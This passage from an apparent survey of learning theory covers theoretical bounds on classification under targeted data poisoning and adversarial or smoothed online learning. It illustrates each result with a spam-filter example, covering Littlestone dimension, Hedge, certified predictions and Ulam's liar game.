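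This defence fails if the adversary knows which examples the learner will pick. For that case, Gao and colleagues split the data into blocks, train one rule on each block and combine the rules' predictions by vote. They also attacked several standard methods on real data and found that accurate methods, such as convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they fit individual training examples more closely.

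### When some rule fits all genuine mail

If η stays fixed as the sample grows, the targeted error no longer goes to zero. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proved that the best achievable targeted error in the realizable case is of order dη.

The lower bound generalizes the newsletter example. It uses d types of message that the class can label in every possible way. Each of d − 1 rare types makes up a share η/2 of genuine mail, and the last type makes up the rest. In a large sample, a rare type almost always accounts for fewer than ηn reports, so the adversary can rewrite every report of that type. The learner then receives the same reports whether the type is spam or legitimate, so it is wrong at least half the time for one of the two labels. Together the rare types make up (d − 1)η/2 of the mail, so the targeted error is at least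 about (d − 1)η/4. The lower bounds on average error did not grow with d because an untargeted adversary has to divide one budget among all the types.

The matching upper bound comes from splitting the sample into blocks, learning a rule from each, and taking a majority vote. The learner uses about 7ηn blocks of at least 1/(7η) examples each. At η = 0.1% and n = 100,000, that makes 700 blocks of about 143 examples. The adversary can alter 100 examples, so it can spoil at most 100 blocks, which is less than a sixth of the votes. If fewer than a sixth of the rules would have been wrong about the target without an attack, fewer than a third are wrong after it, and the majority is still right.

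A good learner trained on 1/(7η) clean examples has an expected error of at most 7dη. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a sixth of the rules are wrong about a random target, even before any tampering, is at most six times that, or 42dη. The method uses no randomness, so the adversary gains nothing by knowing how it works. However, the majority vote may not be a rule in the class. If the learner must output a linear rule, Hanneke and colleagues' best bound is 20d³η.

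### Why deterministic learners fail when readers disagree

In the agnostic case, the same message can have different labels. Suppose a share p of readers consider a newsletter spam, and the filter must predict whether a particular reader will consider it spam. Even the best prediction based on p would be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p).

Suppose p is exactly one half, and the filter follows the majority of 10,000 reports. The number of spam reports typically differs from 5,000 by about 50. An adversary that knows the reader's opinion can tip the majority to the wrong side more than 99% of the time by altering 150 reports (1.5%). The filter then does worse than a coin flip, which would be wrong half the time.

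Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has a weak spot of this kind. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts spam when it trains on honest reports from a newsletter with spam share p. A sensible learner has F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1. F is a polynomial in p, so it is continuous and equals one half at some share q. At q, a random sample is equally likely to lead to either prediction. An inequality of Talagrand implies that nearly every sample is then within about √(n ln(2n)) changes of one that leads to the opposite prediction. That is 315 changes for n = 10,000 and 3,800 for n = 1,000,000, so the share of the sample that has to change shrinks towards zero as n grows. With that many changes, the adversary can make the learner wrong with probability 1 − O(1/n).

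Deterministic learners can still do well when the best rule in the class is nearly perfect. With splitting and voting, their targeted error is at most a constant times the best rule's error, plus a term of order dη. The attack shows that this constant must be at least 2, so deterministic learners cannot meet the usual requirement of agnostic learning, which is to come within a small additive margin of the best rule's error.

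### The poisoned coin

Hanneke and colleagues left open whether randomized learners could do better. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that they can, and that the lowest excess error they can achieve (targeted error minus the error of the best rule in the class) is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. The proof of the lower bound starts with the single newsletter, which is equivalent to a coin with bias p. The learner sees n tosses, some of them altered, and must predict one more.

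If the reader will say "spam", the adversary turns each spam report into a legitimate one with probability η/p. The altered reports then look exactly like honest ones from a newsletter with share p − η, and the learner predicts spam with probability F(p − η). If the reader will say "legitimate", the adversary shifts the share up to p + η in the same way. Writing out the two error probabilities shows that the excess error is at least

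(F(p + η) − F(p − η))/2.

A flat F would therefore help the learner. But F also has to rise from near 0 to near 1 around p = ½, or the learner will often go against the majority even when there is no attack.

This example uses η = 1% and shares between 0.4 and 0.6. Without an attack, the excess error at p = 0.6 is 0.2 · (1 − F(0.6)), which is at least 5 percentage points unless F(0.6) is above ¾. Similarly, the excess error at p = 0.4 is at least 5 points unless F(0.4) is below ¼. If both conditions hold, F rises by at least ½ between 0.4 and 0.6. This interval contains ten steps of width 0.02, so F must rise by at least 0.05 over one of them. If the adversary attacks a newsletter whose share lies in the middle of that step, the learner's excess error is at least 2.5 points. For general η, the same calculation gives a lower bound of √η/4.

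The number of reports altered in this attack is random, averaging at most ηn. To respect a strict limit, Chornomaz and colleagues have the adversary plan for half its budget, so that it rarely needs more than the full budget.

Suppose there are d newsletters, each making up 1/d of the mail. The adversary can use its entire budget on the target's newsletter and alter a share dη of the reports on it. The result for one coin then suggests an excess error of order √(dη).

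This argument has a gap, because the adversary must fix all d shares before it knows the target. If the adversary gave every newsletter the same share p, the learner could pool the reports on all of them, and the altered reports would have little effect. More generally, any pattern among the shares might let the learner infer one newsletter's share from the reports on the others.

The adversary avoids this by drawing each share independently at random, so that the other newsletters carry no information about the target's share. It then can't choose the share at which a given learner is weakest, so it needs one distribution of shares that is bad for every learner. Half the time, it picks a share from an evenly spaced grid between about ½ − √η and ½ + √η. Otherwise, it picks one of the two endpoints and alters nothing. A learner does badly on the grid if its F rises steeply and at the endpoints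 if its F stays flat, and the average loss is of order √η for any F. With d independent draws, the average excess error is of order √(dη), so for every learner at least one combination of shares causes an excess error of at least that order.

The random shares also give a lower bound on learning curves, which track a learner's error on one fixed distribution as the sample grows. Ordinary lower bounds may use a different hard distribution for each sample size, so they don't rule out that every fixed distribution eventually becomes easy. Here the grid has finitely many values, so there are finitely many combinations of shares, and at least one must be hard for infinitely many sample sizes. So for every learner, some fixed distribution keeps producing excess errors of order √(dη), however much data the learner collects.

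### Sampling rules with exponential weights

For a single newsletter, a randomized learner can match the lower bound by picking about 1/η reports at random and going with the majority. At η = 1%, it picks 100 reports. About one of them is false, and it usually takes several false reports to change the majority. Other classes lack this margin, because a single planted example can change the rule that a standard learner picks from a small sample.

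Chornomaz and colleagues instead use the whole sample and choose the rule randomly. For a class of N rules, the learner picks rule h with probability proportional to e^(−t·err(h)), where err(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. The larger t is, the more the choice concentrates on the rules with the fewest errors.

Spreading the choice raises the expected training error by at most (ln N)/t above that of the best rule, but it reduces the adversary's influence. Replacing a share η of the examples changes each err(h) by at most η, so each rule's probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2tη), and the chance of predicting "spam" on any message changes by at most on the order of tη. Setting t = √((ln N)/η) makes both the bound on added error and the bound on this change of order √(η ln N).

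In the newsletter example, the class has two rules, "always spam" and "always legitimate". At η = 1%, t is about 8.3. If 55% of the reports say spam, the learner predicts spam with probability 70%, and an adversary that changes 1% of all reports from "spam" to "legitimate" lowers this to 66%. A deterministic majority rule would not change its answer here, but if the reports were split 50.5 to 49.5, the same attack would reverse it.

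If the class of rules is infinite, the learner first reduces it to a finite one. It draws a small subsample of about √(d/(4η)) examples and keeps one rule for each way the class can label them. For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, that is 50 examples, and with probability at least 90% none of them is corrupt. Two rules that agree on the whole subsample rarely differ by much on new mail, so keeping only one of them usually adds little error. Up to logarithmic factors, ln N is then of order d, and √(η ln N) becomes √(dη).

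The same sampling rule appears in differential privacy as the *exponential mechanism*. Differential privacy requires that the distribution of an algorithm's output hardly changes when one person's record changes, so that the output reveals little about anyone. This implies a weaker guarantee for groups of records. Resistance to targeted poisoning requires much the same stability when a group of ηn records picked by the adversary changes.

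The adversary might also see the learner's random bits before it alters the sample. Chornomaz and colleagues call this public randomness, as opposed to private randomness. They prove that a learner can do as well with public randomness as with private if it uses its bits in the right way. This holds even though the learner is deterministic once its bits are known, and deterministic learners can fail almost always.

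For each message, the learner computes its probability a of predicting spam. It draws one number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicts spam if r ≤ a. In the example, the adversary can move a from 0.70 to 0.66, which changes the prediction only if r falls between those values. This happens 4% of the time. An adversary that knows r can tell whether its attack will work, but cannot make it work more often. The attack on deterministic learners relied on choosing p to suit the learner, but here the adversary must fix p before the learner draws r. The theorem does not cover a spammer that could launch a new newsletter after seeing r.

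### How large the errors are

The table gives both rates for d = 10, without constants or logarithms.

| Corrupted share η | Realizable case: dη | Agnostic case, excess error: √(dη) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

Both rates reach 100% at η = 1/d, but they stop being useful above 50%, because flipping a coin for every message already guarantees an error of 50%. For d = 10, dη passes 50% at η = 5% and √(dη) at η = 2.5%.

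Both match the rates without an adversary, d/n and √(d/n), for a sample of only n = 1/η examples. So at η = 0.1%, a provider with ten million reports is about as well protected against a targeted attack as one that trains on 1,000 clean reports.

The constants in the proven bounds leave a wide range of possible error rates. At d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the upper bound of 42dη in the realizable case is 42%, while the general lower bound of dη/32 is 0.03%. In the agnostic case, the lower bound of √(dη)/36 is 0.3%. The upper bound there is 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)), which at d = 10 drops below 100% only when fewer than about one example in two million is corrupt. So the theorems establish how the error grows with d and η, but they do not give a provider a usable error estimate for its own filter.

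### Certifying single predictions

A provider may care less about the share of mail at risk than about whether it can trust the prediction on a particular message. Splitting and voting gives a partial answer. If 600 of 700 rules call a message spam, an adversary would have to alter examples in 250 blocks to undo the majority, so the prediction is stable against 249 altered examples. But a stable prediction can still be wrong, since a filter that calls every message legitimate is perfectly stable and misses all the spam.

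*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) presents a learner that outputs a label and a fraction for each message. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to the class and the adversary has corrupted at most that fraction of the training data, even if it aimed every change at that message.

To compute the level, the learner finds the fewest training errors made by any rule that labels the message spam, and the fewest made by any rule that labels it legitimate. Suppose that, on 10,000 reports, these numbers are 40 and 300. If the message were legitimate, the true rule would disagree with at least 300 reports, and the adversary would have had to alter all of them. The learner therefore outputs "spam" with a level of 299 in 10,000, or 2.99%. If the two numbers are equal, the certificate is empty, so the learner gives no label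 and sets the level to −1.

An adversary within the certified level cannot cause a wrong prediction, but it can still lower the level or remove the guarantee entirely. Balcan and colleagues showed when a learner can keep a message's level at η or higher under every attack with budget η. Every rule that differs from the true rule on at most a fraction 2η of the clean sample must give the message the same label. No learner whose certificates are always correct can do this for any other message, because if a rule within that distance gives the message the other label, the adversary can split the evidence evenly between the two rules, as under nasty noise.

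The share of mail that keeps its certificate depends on the class of rules. For thresholds on a suspicion score, only messages close to the true threshold lose their certificate, at most 2η of the mail on either side, so about 96% of the mail keeps it when η = 1%. For linear rules on 9 features spread uniformly over a ball, Balcan and colleagues calculate that more than 80% keeps it at the same η. But if the class can label 100 equally common types of message in every possible way, an adversary with η = 1% can remove the 1% certificate from any message it chooses.

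The guarantee also requires the true rule to be in the class, which the provider usually can't check. Without that assumption (the agnostic case), the guarantee is weaker, and the learner can be confidently wrong about a message if every low-error rule in the class is wrong about it.

### Attackers with limited computing power

The impossibility proofs show that a damaging set of changes exists, but not that anyone could find it in reasonable time. Finding it might be too hard, as breaking a good cipher is.

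Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, largely ruled out computational hardness as a defense against this kind of attack. Their result covers any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time and any failure that an attacker can check efficiently, such as a wrong label on one chosen message. If the failure already happens with constant probability over the random draw of the n training examples, a polynomial-time attacker can make it almost certain by replacing on the order of √n of them. The attack is clean-label, meaning that every replacement has its correct label. For a million examples, √n is 1,000, or 0.1% of the data, ignoring constant factors. The attacker can decide whether to replace each example as it arrives, without seeing the sample in advance.

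The theorem's main restriction is that the filter must already have some real chance of misjudging the target message. It applies to a message that the filter would misjudge after one training run in ten, but not to one that it gets right after virtually every run. Hanneke and colleagues note that results of this type show that an attacker can raise the error on a given message, but not how much of the mail is vulnerable. In the realizable case, their voting learner limits that share to order dη, however much computing power the attacker has.

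## Can a learner succeed when the adversary chooses every example?

Someone who poisons a fixed sample leaves most of the data genuine, but in online learning the adversary can choose every message and every label. It may still have to keep the sequence realizable, meaning that some rule in the class must fit all the labels once the sequence ends. This restriction does not help the learner when the rules are thresholds on a suspicion score.

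Thresholds are easy to learn online when the messages are random. Suppose a filter sets its threshold at the lowest score among the spam messages so far. It misclassifies message t only if that message is spam and scores lower than all earlier spam. Independent draws from one distribution are equally likely to arrive in any order, so this happens with probability at most 1/t. Over 10,000 messages, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, or about 9.8.

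An adversary that chooses the messages would start with one that scores 0.5. If the filter predicts "spam", the adversary reveals "legitimate", so the spam threshold must lie above 0.5, and the next message scores 0.75. If the filter predicts "legitimate", the adversary reveals "spam" and continues with 0.25. In every round it presents the midpoint of the interval where the threshold can still lie and declares the prediction wrong. The interval halves each time but never becomes empty, so some threshold always fits all the labels. After 10,000 rounds the filter has made 10,000 mistakes. Randomizing the predictions only halves the expected number of mistakes, because the adversary can choose each label by a coin toss, which makes any prediction wrong half the time.

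The attack needs scores of unlimited precision. With only n possible thresholds, the adversary can force log₂ n mistakes, rounded down (nine for 1,000 thresholds), and a learner that uses binary search makes no more than that. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, credit this result to Maass and Turán. The adversary must also be able to place each message exactly where it wants, which it cannot do if it controls only a distribution that has to stay spread out.

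### Mistake trees

The adversary's plan forms a tree. The root is the first message, which has a score of 0.5, and it has one branch for each label. The "spam" branch leads to a message with a score of 0.25, and the "legitimate" branch to one with a score of 0.75. Each of these messages also has two branches, so the tree has four paths from the root to the bottom. A different threshold fits each path, for example 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9.

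A *mistake tree* for a class is a complete binary tree of this kind in which, for every path, some rule in the class fits all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension L is the depth of the deepest mistake tree, or infinity if mistake trees of every depth exist.

Any mistake tree gives the adversary a strategy. It presents the message at the root, reveals the label that the learner did not predict, follows that branch, and repeats. With a tree of depth L, it forces L mistakes on any deterministic learner, and the labels stay realizable because some rule fits the path. Against a randomized learner, the adversary picks each branch by coin toss and forces L/2 mistakes on average. It can sometimes force more by using trees whose paths differ in length. Filmus and colleagues proved that the best randomized learner's expected number of mistakes is exactly half the largest average path length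 of any mistake tree. This expected number lies between L/2 and L.

L is at least the VC dimension d. If the class can label d messages in every possible way, we can build a mistake tree of depth d by putting the first message on the top level, the second on the next level, and so on. L can be larger than d because the next message in a mistake tree can depend on the labels so far. For thresholds, L is infinite even though d = 1.

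### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

In 1988, Nick Littlestone proved that a learner can always limit itself to at most L mistakes. His Standard Optimal Algorithm (SOA) keeps the set V of all rules that fit every label so far. When a message arrives, it splits V into the rules that label the message spam and those that label it legitimate. It then predicts the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension.

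Suppose V has dimension 5. The two parts cannot both have dimension 5, because the adversary could then join their two trees under the new message into a mistake tree of depth 6 for V. So at least one part has dimension 4 or less. If the prediction is wrong, the rules that remain are those in the part with the smaller dimension. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, and the dimension cannot fall below zero while some rule still fits, so the learner makes at most L mistakes.

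SOA's predictions need not match any single rule in the class. Consider a million types of message and a class in which each rule labels exactly one type as spam. SOA predicts "legitimate" for every type until its first mistake, which reveals the right rule, so L = 1. A deterministic learner that had to choose a rule from the class before each message would always have one type marked as spam. The adversary could present that type with the label "legitimate", which eliminates only one rule, and repeat this to force 999,999 mistakes. Randomizing over the rules in the class avoids most of these mistakes. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) gives an expected number of mistakes of order L log T for such learners.

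SOA is often impractical because it must compute two Littlestone dimensions in every round, and computing L is hard in general. Daga and Ramu found the exact value for intervals, where a message is spam if its score lies between two limits. With 1,000 possible scores, L is 18, twice the value for 1,000 thresholds. An obvious strategy is to predict "legitimate" until the first spam message appears, then run a binary search for each limit. This is nearly optimal, but for about half of the possible score counts below 100,000, an adversary can force one extra mistake.

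### Which classes have a finite Littlestone dimension?

For a class of N rules, L is at most log₂ N, because each of the 2^L paths in a mistake tree needs a different rule. For infinite classes, a small change in the form of the rules can determine whether L is finite. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (Bun, Livni and Moran, 2021) notes that L is finite for rules defined by polynomial equations of a fixed degree. If inequalities replace the equations, L can become infinite while d stays finite.

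In a plane, one such class consists of the rules "spam if the message lies on a certain line". A learner can treat every new point as legitimate until it has seen spam at two different points, which determine the line, so it makes at most two mistakes. For the rules "spam if the message lies on one side of a certain line", the adversary can place all its messages along one axis and play the threshold game forever. These rules therefore have infinite L, although a moderate-sized random sample is enough to learn them.

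A class has infinite L exactly when it contains threshold-like families of every finite length. This follows from a theorem by the logician Saharon Shelah that relates the size of L to the number of thresholds in the class. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) restates the theorem in the language of learning.

The same condition determines whether a class can be learned under differential privacy, a stability requirement that resembles resistance to targeted poisoning. Bun and colleagues completed a proof that a class has a learner satisfying approximate differential privacy if and only if L is finite. This result doesn't guarantee efficient learning, because the sample size they prove sufficient for the private learner grows doubly exponentially with L.

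### When no rule fits every label

If the adversary can choose any labels, the learner can only aim for low regret, and it must randomize to achieve even that. The standard method is *Hedge*, also known as exponential weights.

The Hedge algorithm weights the N rules in a class the same way as the defence against targeted poisoning, but updates the weights after every round. A rule that has made m mistakes so far has weight e^(−s·m), for some small positive s. The learner predicts "spam" with probability equal to the share of the total weight on rules that label the message spam.

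The regret bound comes from following the total weight, which starts at N. If the learner errs with probability q in some round, the new total is at most e^(−sq + s²/8) times the old one, by an inequality of Hoeffding. After T rounds with M expected mistakes, the total is therefore at most N·e^(−sM + s²T/8). It is also at least e^(−sk), the weight of the best rule, if that rule made k mistakes. Comparing the two gives

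M − k ≤ (ln N)/s + sT/8.

The right side is smallest when s = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N). With 1,000 thresholds and 10,000 messages, s is about 0.074, so each mistake reduces a rule's weight by about 7%. The regret is then at most 186, or 1.9% of the messages. Over a million messages, it is at most 1,858, or 0.19%.

An infinite class has no finite N, but if L is finite, Hedge can work with a finite set of simulated learners instead. Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026), in *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces*, describe one such set. Each simulated learner runs SOA but updates it only in a fixed set of at most L rounds. For any rule in the class, one of them updates exactly in those rounds where the rule is right and its own prediction is wrong. Each such update lowers the dimension, so there are at most L of them, and this simulated learner makes at most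 L more mistakes than the rule. There are at most (eT/L)^L simulated learners, so the regret is at most

L + √((T/2) · L · ln(eT/L)).

The adversary can force regret of order √(LT). It takes a mistake tree of depth L and presents each message on its path T/L times, labeling it by coin toss each time. It then follows the branch for whichever label came up more often. Every learner errs in half of the rounds on average. The rule that fits the path predicts the more frequent label for each message, so on average it makes about 0.4·√(T/L) fewer errors per message than the learner. Over L messages, the difference adds up to about 0.4·√(LT). Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz proved a lower bound of this order in 2009, but their upper bound was larger by a factor of √(log T).

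### A law of large numbers against an adversary

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) removed that factor in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, which proved that the optimal regret is of order √(LT). Their proof starts from a question about sampling.

A provider that cannot store all its mail might keep a random sample and use it to estimate, for every threshold, what share of all mail scores above it. If the mail does not depend on what the provider keeps, a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² makes all these estimates accurate to within ε at once, with probability 1 − δ. But an adversary that sees which messages the provider keeps can ruin the estimates. It can score each new message above every message kept so far and below every message discarded so far, so that all the kept messages end up scoring below all the discarded ones. If the provider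 kept 1% of the mail, some threshold then has 99% of the mail above it but none of the sample.

Alon and colleagues proved that a family of rules allows accurate estimates against such an adversary exactly when L is finite. When it is, simple random sampling works with a sample of order (L + log(1/δ))/ε², however long the stream of mail is. This is the usual formula with L in place of d.

The proof reduces sampling to a colouring game. The adversary chooses messages one at a time, a coin toss colours each one red or blue, and the adversary sees the colour before choosing the next message. The question is how large the imbalance between red and blue can be among the messages that any one rule labels spam. The expected size of the largest imbalance also determines the optimal regret, up to constants, as Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari had shown. If the colours serve as labels, no learner can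 predict them better than chance, but a large imbalance means that some rule matched them well by luck.

To bound the imbalance, Alon and colleagues approximate the rules at several levels of precision. For each fraction α of the rounds, they construct a probability distribution over simulated learners. For any rule and any sequence, a learner drawn from this distribution has probability at least (α/c)^L of agreeing with the rule in all but αT rounds, where c is a constant. The distribution serves the same purpose as a set of (c/α)^L simulated learners that approximates the whole class.

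Moving from precision α to the next level changes the predictions in only about αT rounds, which adds an imbalance of order √(αT · L · log(c/α)). For α = 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, these imbalances shrink fast enough that their sum is of order √(LT). The older proofs required exact agreement in a single step, which needs an α below 1/T and introduces a factor of log T.

Ashkezari and Ben-David proved that the rate √(LT) also holds with more than two labels, even infinitely many. In the mistake tree for this setting, the two branches below a message can carry any two different labels. Sorting mail into a thousand folders therefore worsens a filter's rate only if the number of folders raises L.

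### A limited number of lies

The bound √(LT) grows with the length of the sequence even if the best rule is almost perfect. A learner can do better if only a few labels contradict that rule. Ulam's game is a simple model of limited lying. One player thinks of a number between one and a million, and the other has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Without lies, 20 questions are enough, because each one can halve the candidates and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked how many are needed if one answer may be a lie. Asking every question twice, and a third time if the answers differ, can take 41 questions.

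A counting argument gives a lower limit. Fix a strategy with q questions for N numbers. Each number can lead to q + 1 different sequences of answers: the truthful one, and one for each question at which the lie could fall. If the strategy always works, no two numbers can lead to the same sequence. Since there are only 2^q sequences, the strategy needs

2^q ≥ N(q + 1).

For N = 1,000,000 and q = 24, the left side is about 16.8 million and the right side is 25 million, so 24 questions are too few. For q = 25, the left side is about 33.6 million and the right side is 26 million.

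*A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a strategy that needs only 25 questions. The questioner first asks for each of the number's 20 binary digits. The answers spell out either the number itself or, if one answer was a lie, a number that differs from it in one digit. The questioner then has five questions left to decide between the number spelled out and the 20 others that differ from it in one digit.

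The questioner now asks whether the number is in a set containing the leading candidate and 11 of the others. After a "no", the leading candidate is possible only if this answer was the lie, and the nine candidates outside the set are possible only if the lie came earlier. Either way the lie has been used, so the four remaining questions are enough to separate these ten candidates. After a "yes", the leading candidate and 11 others remain, and the questioner asks about the leading candidate and four of the others. By continuing in this way, the questioner always finds the number within the five questions.

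Pelc had shown that the smallest q that satisfies the counting condition is enough for every even N, while odd N requires a slightly stricter condition. With two lies, by the same kind of count, a million numbers require at least 29 questions.

In online learning, the numbers correspond to rules and the answers to labels, and a lie is a label that contradicts the best rule. But here the adversary chooses the questions, and only wrong predictions count. Filmus and colleagues solved this version by counting each rule's mistakes in a similar way. The learner discards a rule once more than k labels have contradicted it. It then predicts much as SOA does, using a version of the Littlestone dimension that accounts for how many more mistakes each rule is allowed.

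If the best rule makes k mistakes, a learner's optimal expected number of mistakes is k + Θ(√(kL) + L), where Θ means that the terms in parentheses are exact up to constant factors. A deterministic learner makes 2k mistakes plus terms of order √(kL) + L. With two rules that always disagree and k = 100, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make 201 mistakes, while the best randomized learner makes about 105.7 on average.

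This improves on √(LT) when k is much smaller than T. If L = 9 and the best rule errs on 100 of a million messages, √(kL) + L is 39 and √(LT) is 3,000, ignoring constants. The learner does not need to know k, because it can run one such method for every possible k and combine their predictions. Doing so multiplies the square-root term by a logarithmic factor.

### What low regret guarantees

The questioner knows the number at the end of Ulam's game, but a learner that makes few mistakes may still not have identified the true rule, because the adversary can keep presenting messages on which all the remaining rules agree. For example, if no message scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the filter cannot determine where in that range the threshold lies. The guarantee covers only predictions on the sequence the adversary chose, and it treats that sequence as fixed even if a different filter would have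 led senders to write different messages.

False labels weaken the guarantee further. Suppose the true rule is in the class and k of the labels are false. The true rule errs k times on the labels shown, so the learner makes at most about k + √(kL) + L mistakes on them, leaving out constants. Measured against the true labels, it can make up to k more. If k is a fixed share η of all rounds, the √(kL) and L terms become negligible relative to T as T grows, and the bound on the error rate approaches 2η. ERM guarantees the same error rate on a fixed sample under nasty noise.

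## How much randomness in the data makes online learning possible again?

An adversary has to place every message at an exact score to keep bisecting the range of possible thresholds. A *smoothed* adversary can only pick a probability distribution in each round, and the message is then drawn at random from it. For a fixed base distribution μ over messages and a number σ between 0 and 1, the adversary's distribution may not give any set of messages more than 1/σ times its probability under μ. The adversary still sees all earlier messages and predictions before it chooses, and it can attach any label.

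At σ = 1, the adversary must use μ itself, so the messages are independent draws from μ. If μ spreads scores evenly between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.01, the adversary can put all its probability on an interval of width 0.01, but not on a narrower one. As σ goes to 0, the restriction disappears. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari proposed the model in *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries* (2011) for classes like thresholds, which have d = 1 but infinite L.

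Suppose some threshold fits all the labels, and the filter sets its own threshold in the middle of the interval that could still contain the true one. It can only misclassify messages inside that interval, and each mistake at least halves the interval. After at most log₂(T/σ) mistakes, rounded up, the interval is no wider than σ/T. From then on, the adversary can place a message in the interval with probability at most 1/T per round, which adds at most one expected mistake over all T rounds. For σ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the expected total is at most 21, while the unrestricted adversary could force 10,000.

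### Hiding the messages in an independent sample

For other classes, and for labels that no rule fits, the learner can run Hedge on a finite *cover*, a set of rules chosen so that every rule in the class has a neighbour in the set that disagrees with it on at most a share ε of messages under μ. A cover needs at most (41/ε)^d rules. The adversary can raise the probability of a disagreement to at most ε/σ, so any one rule and its neighbour disagree on at most Tε/σ messages on average.

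That average isn't enough, because regret compares the learner with whichever rule turns out best. An adaptive adversary could watch where the first messages fall and steer later ones towards the same disagreements. Against an oblivious adversary, the draws are independent, and standard VC theory bounds all the disagreements at once. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) gives a regret bound of order √(dT log(T/σ)) in this case and notes that the argument fails for adaptive adversaries.

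Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, repaired it with a *coupling*, a way of generating two random sequences together so that one can be compared with the other. In the simplest case, there are n equally common types of message, and the adversary picks a set S of at least σn types, from which chance selects one. Every other permitted distribution is a mixture of such choices. The following procedure imitates one round:

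1. Draw k messages independently from μ, ignoring S.
2. If any of them belong to S, present one of those, picked at random.
3. If none does, draw a fresh message from S.

Either way, the message is a random member of S, as the adversary intended. The procedure reaches step 3 with probability at most (1 − σ)^k. Because step 1 ignores S, the k draws are independent of everything that happened before, however the adversary picks S. So with probability at least 1 − T(1 − σ)^k, all T messages are among kT independent draws from μ. For example, if σ = 0.01, T = 10,000 and k = 1,375, then with probability above 99%, all 10,000 of the adversary's messages are among 13.75 million independent draws.

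Adding messages can only increase the number on which two rules disagree. It is therefore enough to bound the disagreements in the large independent sample, where VC theory applies again. With ε of order σ/T, they number at most about d log(T/σ), even for the worst rule. The large sample exists only in the proof, and the learner just runs Hedge on the cover. Its regret is at most of order

√(dT log(T/(dσ))) + d log(T/(dσ)),

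up to smaller logarithmic factors. Haghtalab and colleagues also show that for some classes no learner can do better than order √(dT log(1/(dσ))). So a finite VC dimension is sufficient again, and the adversary gains almost nothing from adapting.

Regret depends only mildly on σ because a smoothed adversary can reliably bisect the interval only about log₂(1/σ) times before it becomes too narrow to target. Lowering σ from 0.01 to 0.000001 gives the adversary about 13 more bisections. Regret is sublinear in T for any fixed σ, but if σ can shrink as fast as 2^(−T), the adversary can bisect in every round and regret is linear again.

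### When the learner does not know the base distribution

Building the cover requires knowledge of μ, whereas PAC learning requires no knowledge of the distribution. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) gives the first learner that handles arbitrary labels without this knowledge. The learner keeps one rule for each way the class can label the messages seen so far, runs Hedge on these rules, and periodically refreshes the set. Refreshing at equal intervals gives a regret of order (dT²/σ)^(1/3), and a nested schedule of long and short intervals improves this to √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors.

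When the learner doesn't know the base distribution, 1/σ appears outside the logarithm, and Blanchard proves that this is unavoidable for some classes, even if a rule fits every label. The adversary exploits regions the learner has never seen. It could move all its messages to a new region about 1/σ times before it runs out of base probability. It does better by sending only a share q from the new region and the rest from familiar ones, because it can then use about 1/(qσ) new regions. The best q shrinks as 1/√T, which gives a lower bound of √(dT/σ).

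All these learners track an enormous number of rules. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, present a learner that instead runs ERM only once per round. It represents labels as +1 and −1 and adds a fresh standard normal random number to each past label. ERM then uses the sign of each result as the label and its absolute value as the weight of that message. This reverses about 16% of the past labels in any round. Without the noise, ERM would be predictable, and an adversary could always reveal the opposite label. The method does not require μ, σ or T as inputs, and its regret is of order d√(T/σ), a factor of √d above the optimum.

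The table gives the three rates for d = 10 and a million messages, as a share of all messages. It leaves out constants and, in the last two columns, logarithmic factors.

| σ | Base distribution known | Unknown, best possible | Unknown, one ERM run per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 1.4% | 32% | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 1.6% | No guarantee | No guarantee |

*Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Chen and Yu, 2026) proves a regret rate of √(dT/σ), again up to logarithmic factors, for predicting numbers under squared loss. Here d is the pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued predictors. The adversary can choose any response between −1 and 1, and the learner doesn't know μ. Blanchard had proved this rate for regression only against a predictor fixed in advance, while Chen and Yu prove it against the best predictor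 in hindsight. Their learner runs Hedge over (2T + 1)^T simulated learners, which is too many to run in practice. For linear predictors on two or more features, they prove a matching lower bound whenever σ is below 1. With a single feature, or with σ = 1, the regret grows only logarithmically in T.

### Which families of distributions permit learning?

A bound on density is sufficient for learning but can be stricter than necessary. In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) let the adversary choose from an arbitrary family of distributions and asked when sublinear regret is possible for a given class. For thresholds, there must be a single base distribution such that any interval with a small enough base probability also has a small probability under every distribution in the family. For linear rules, the same must hold for strips between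 parallel lines or planes.

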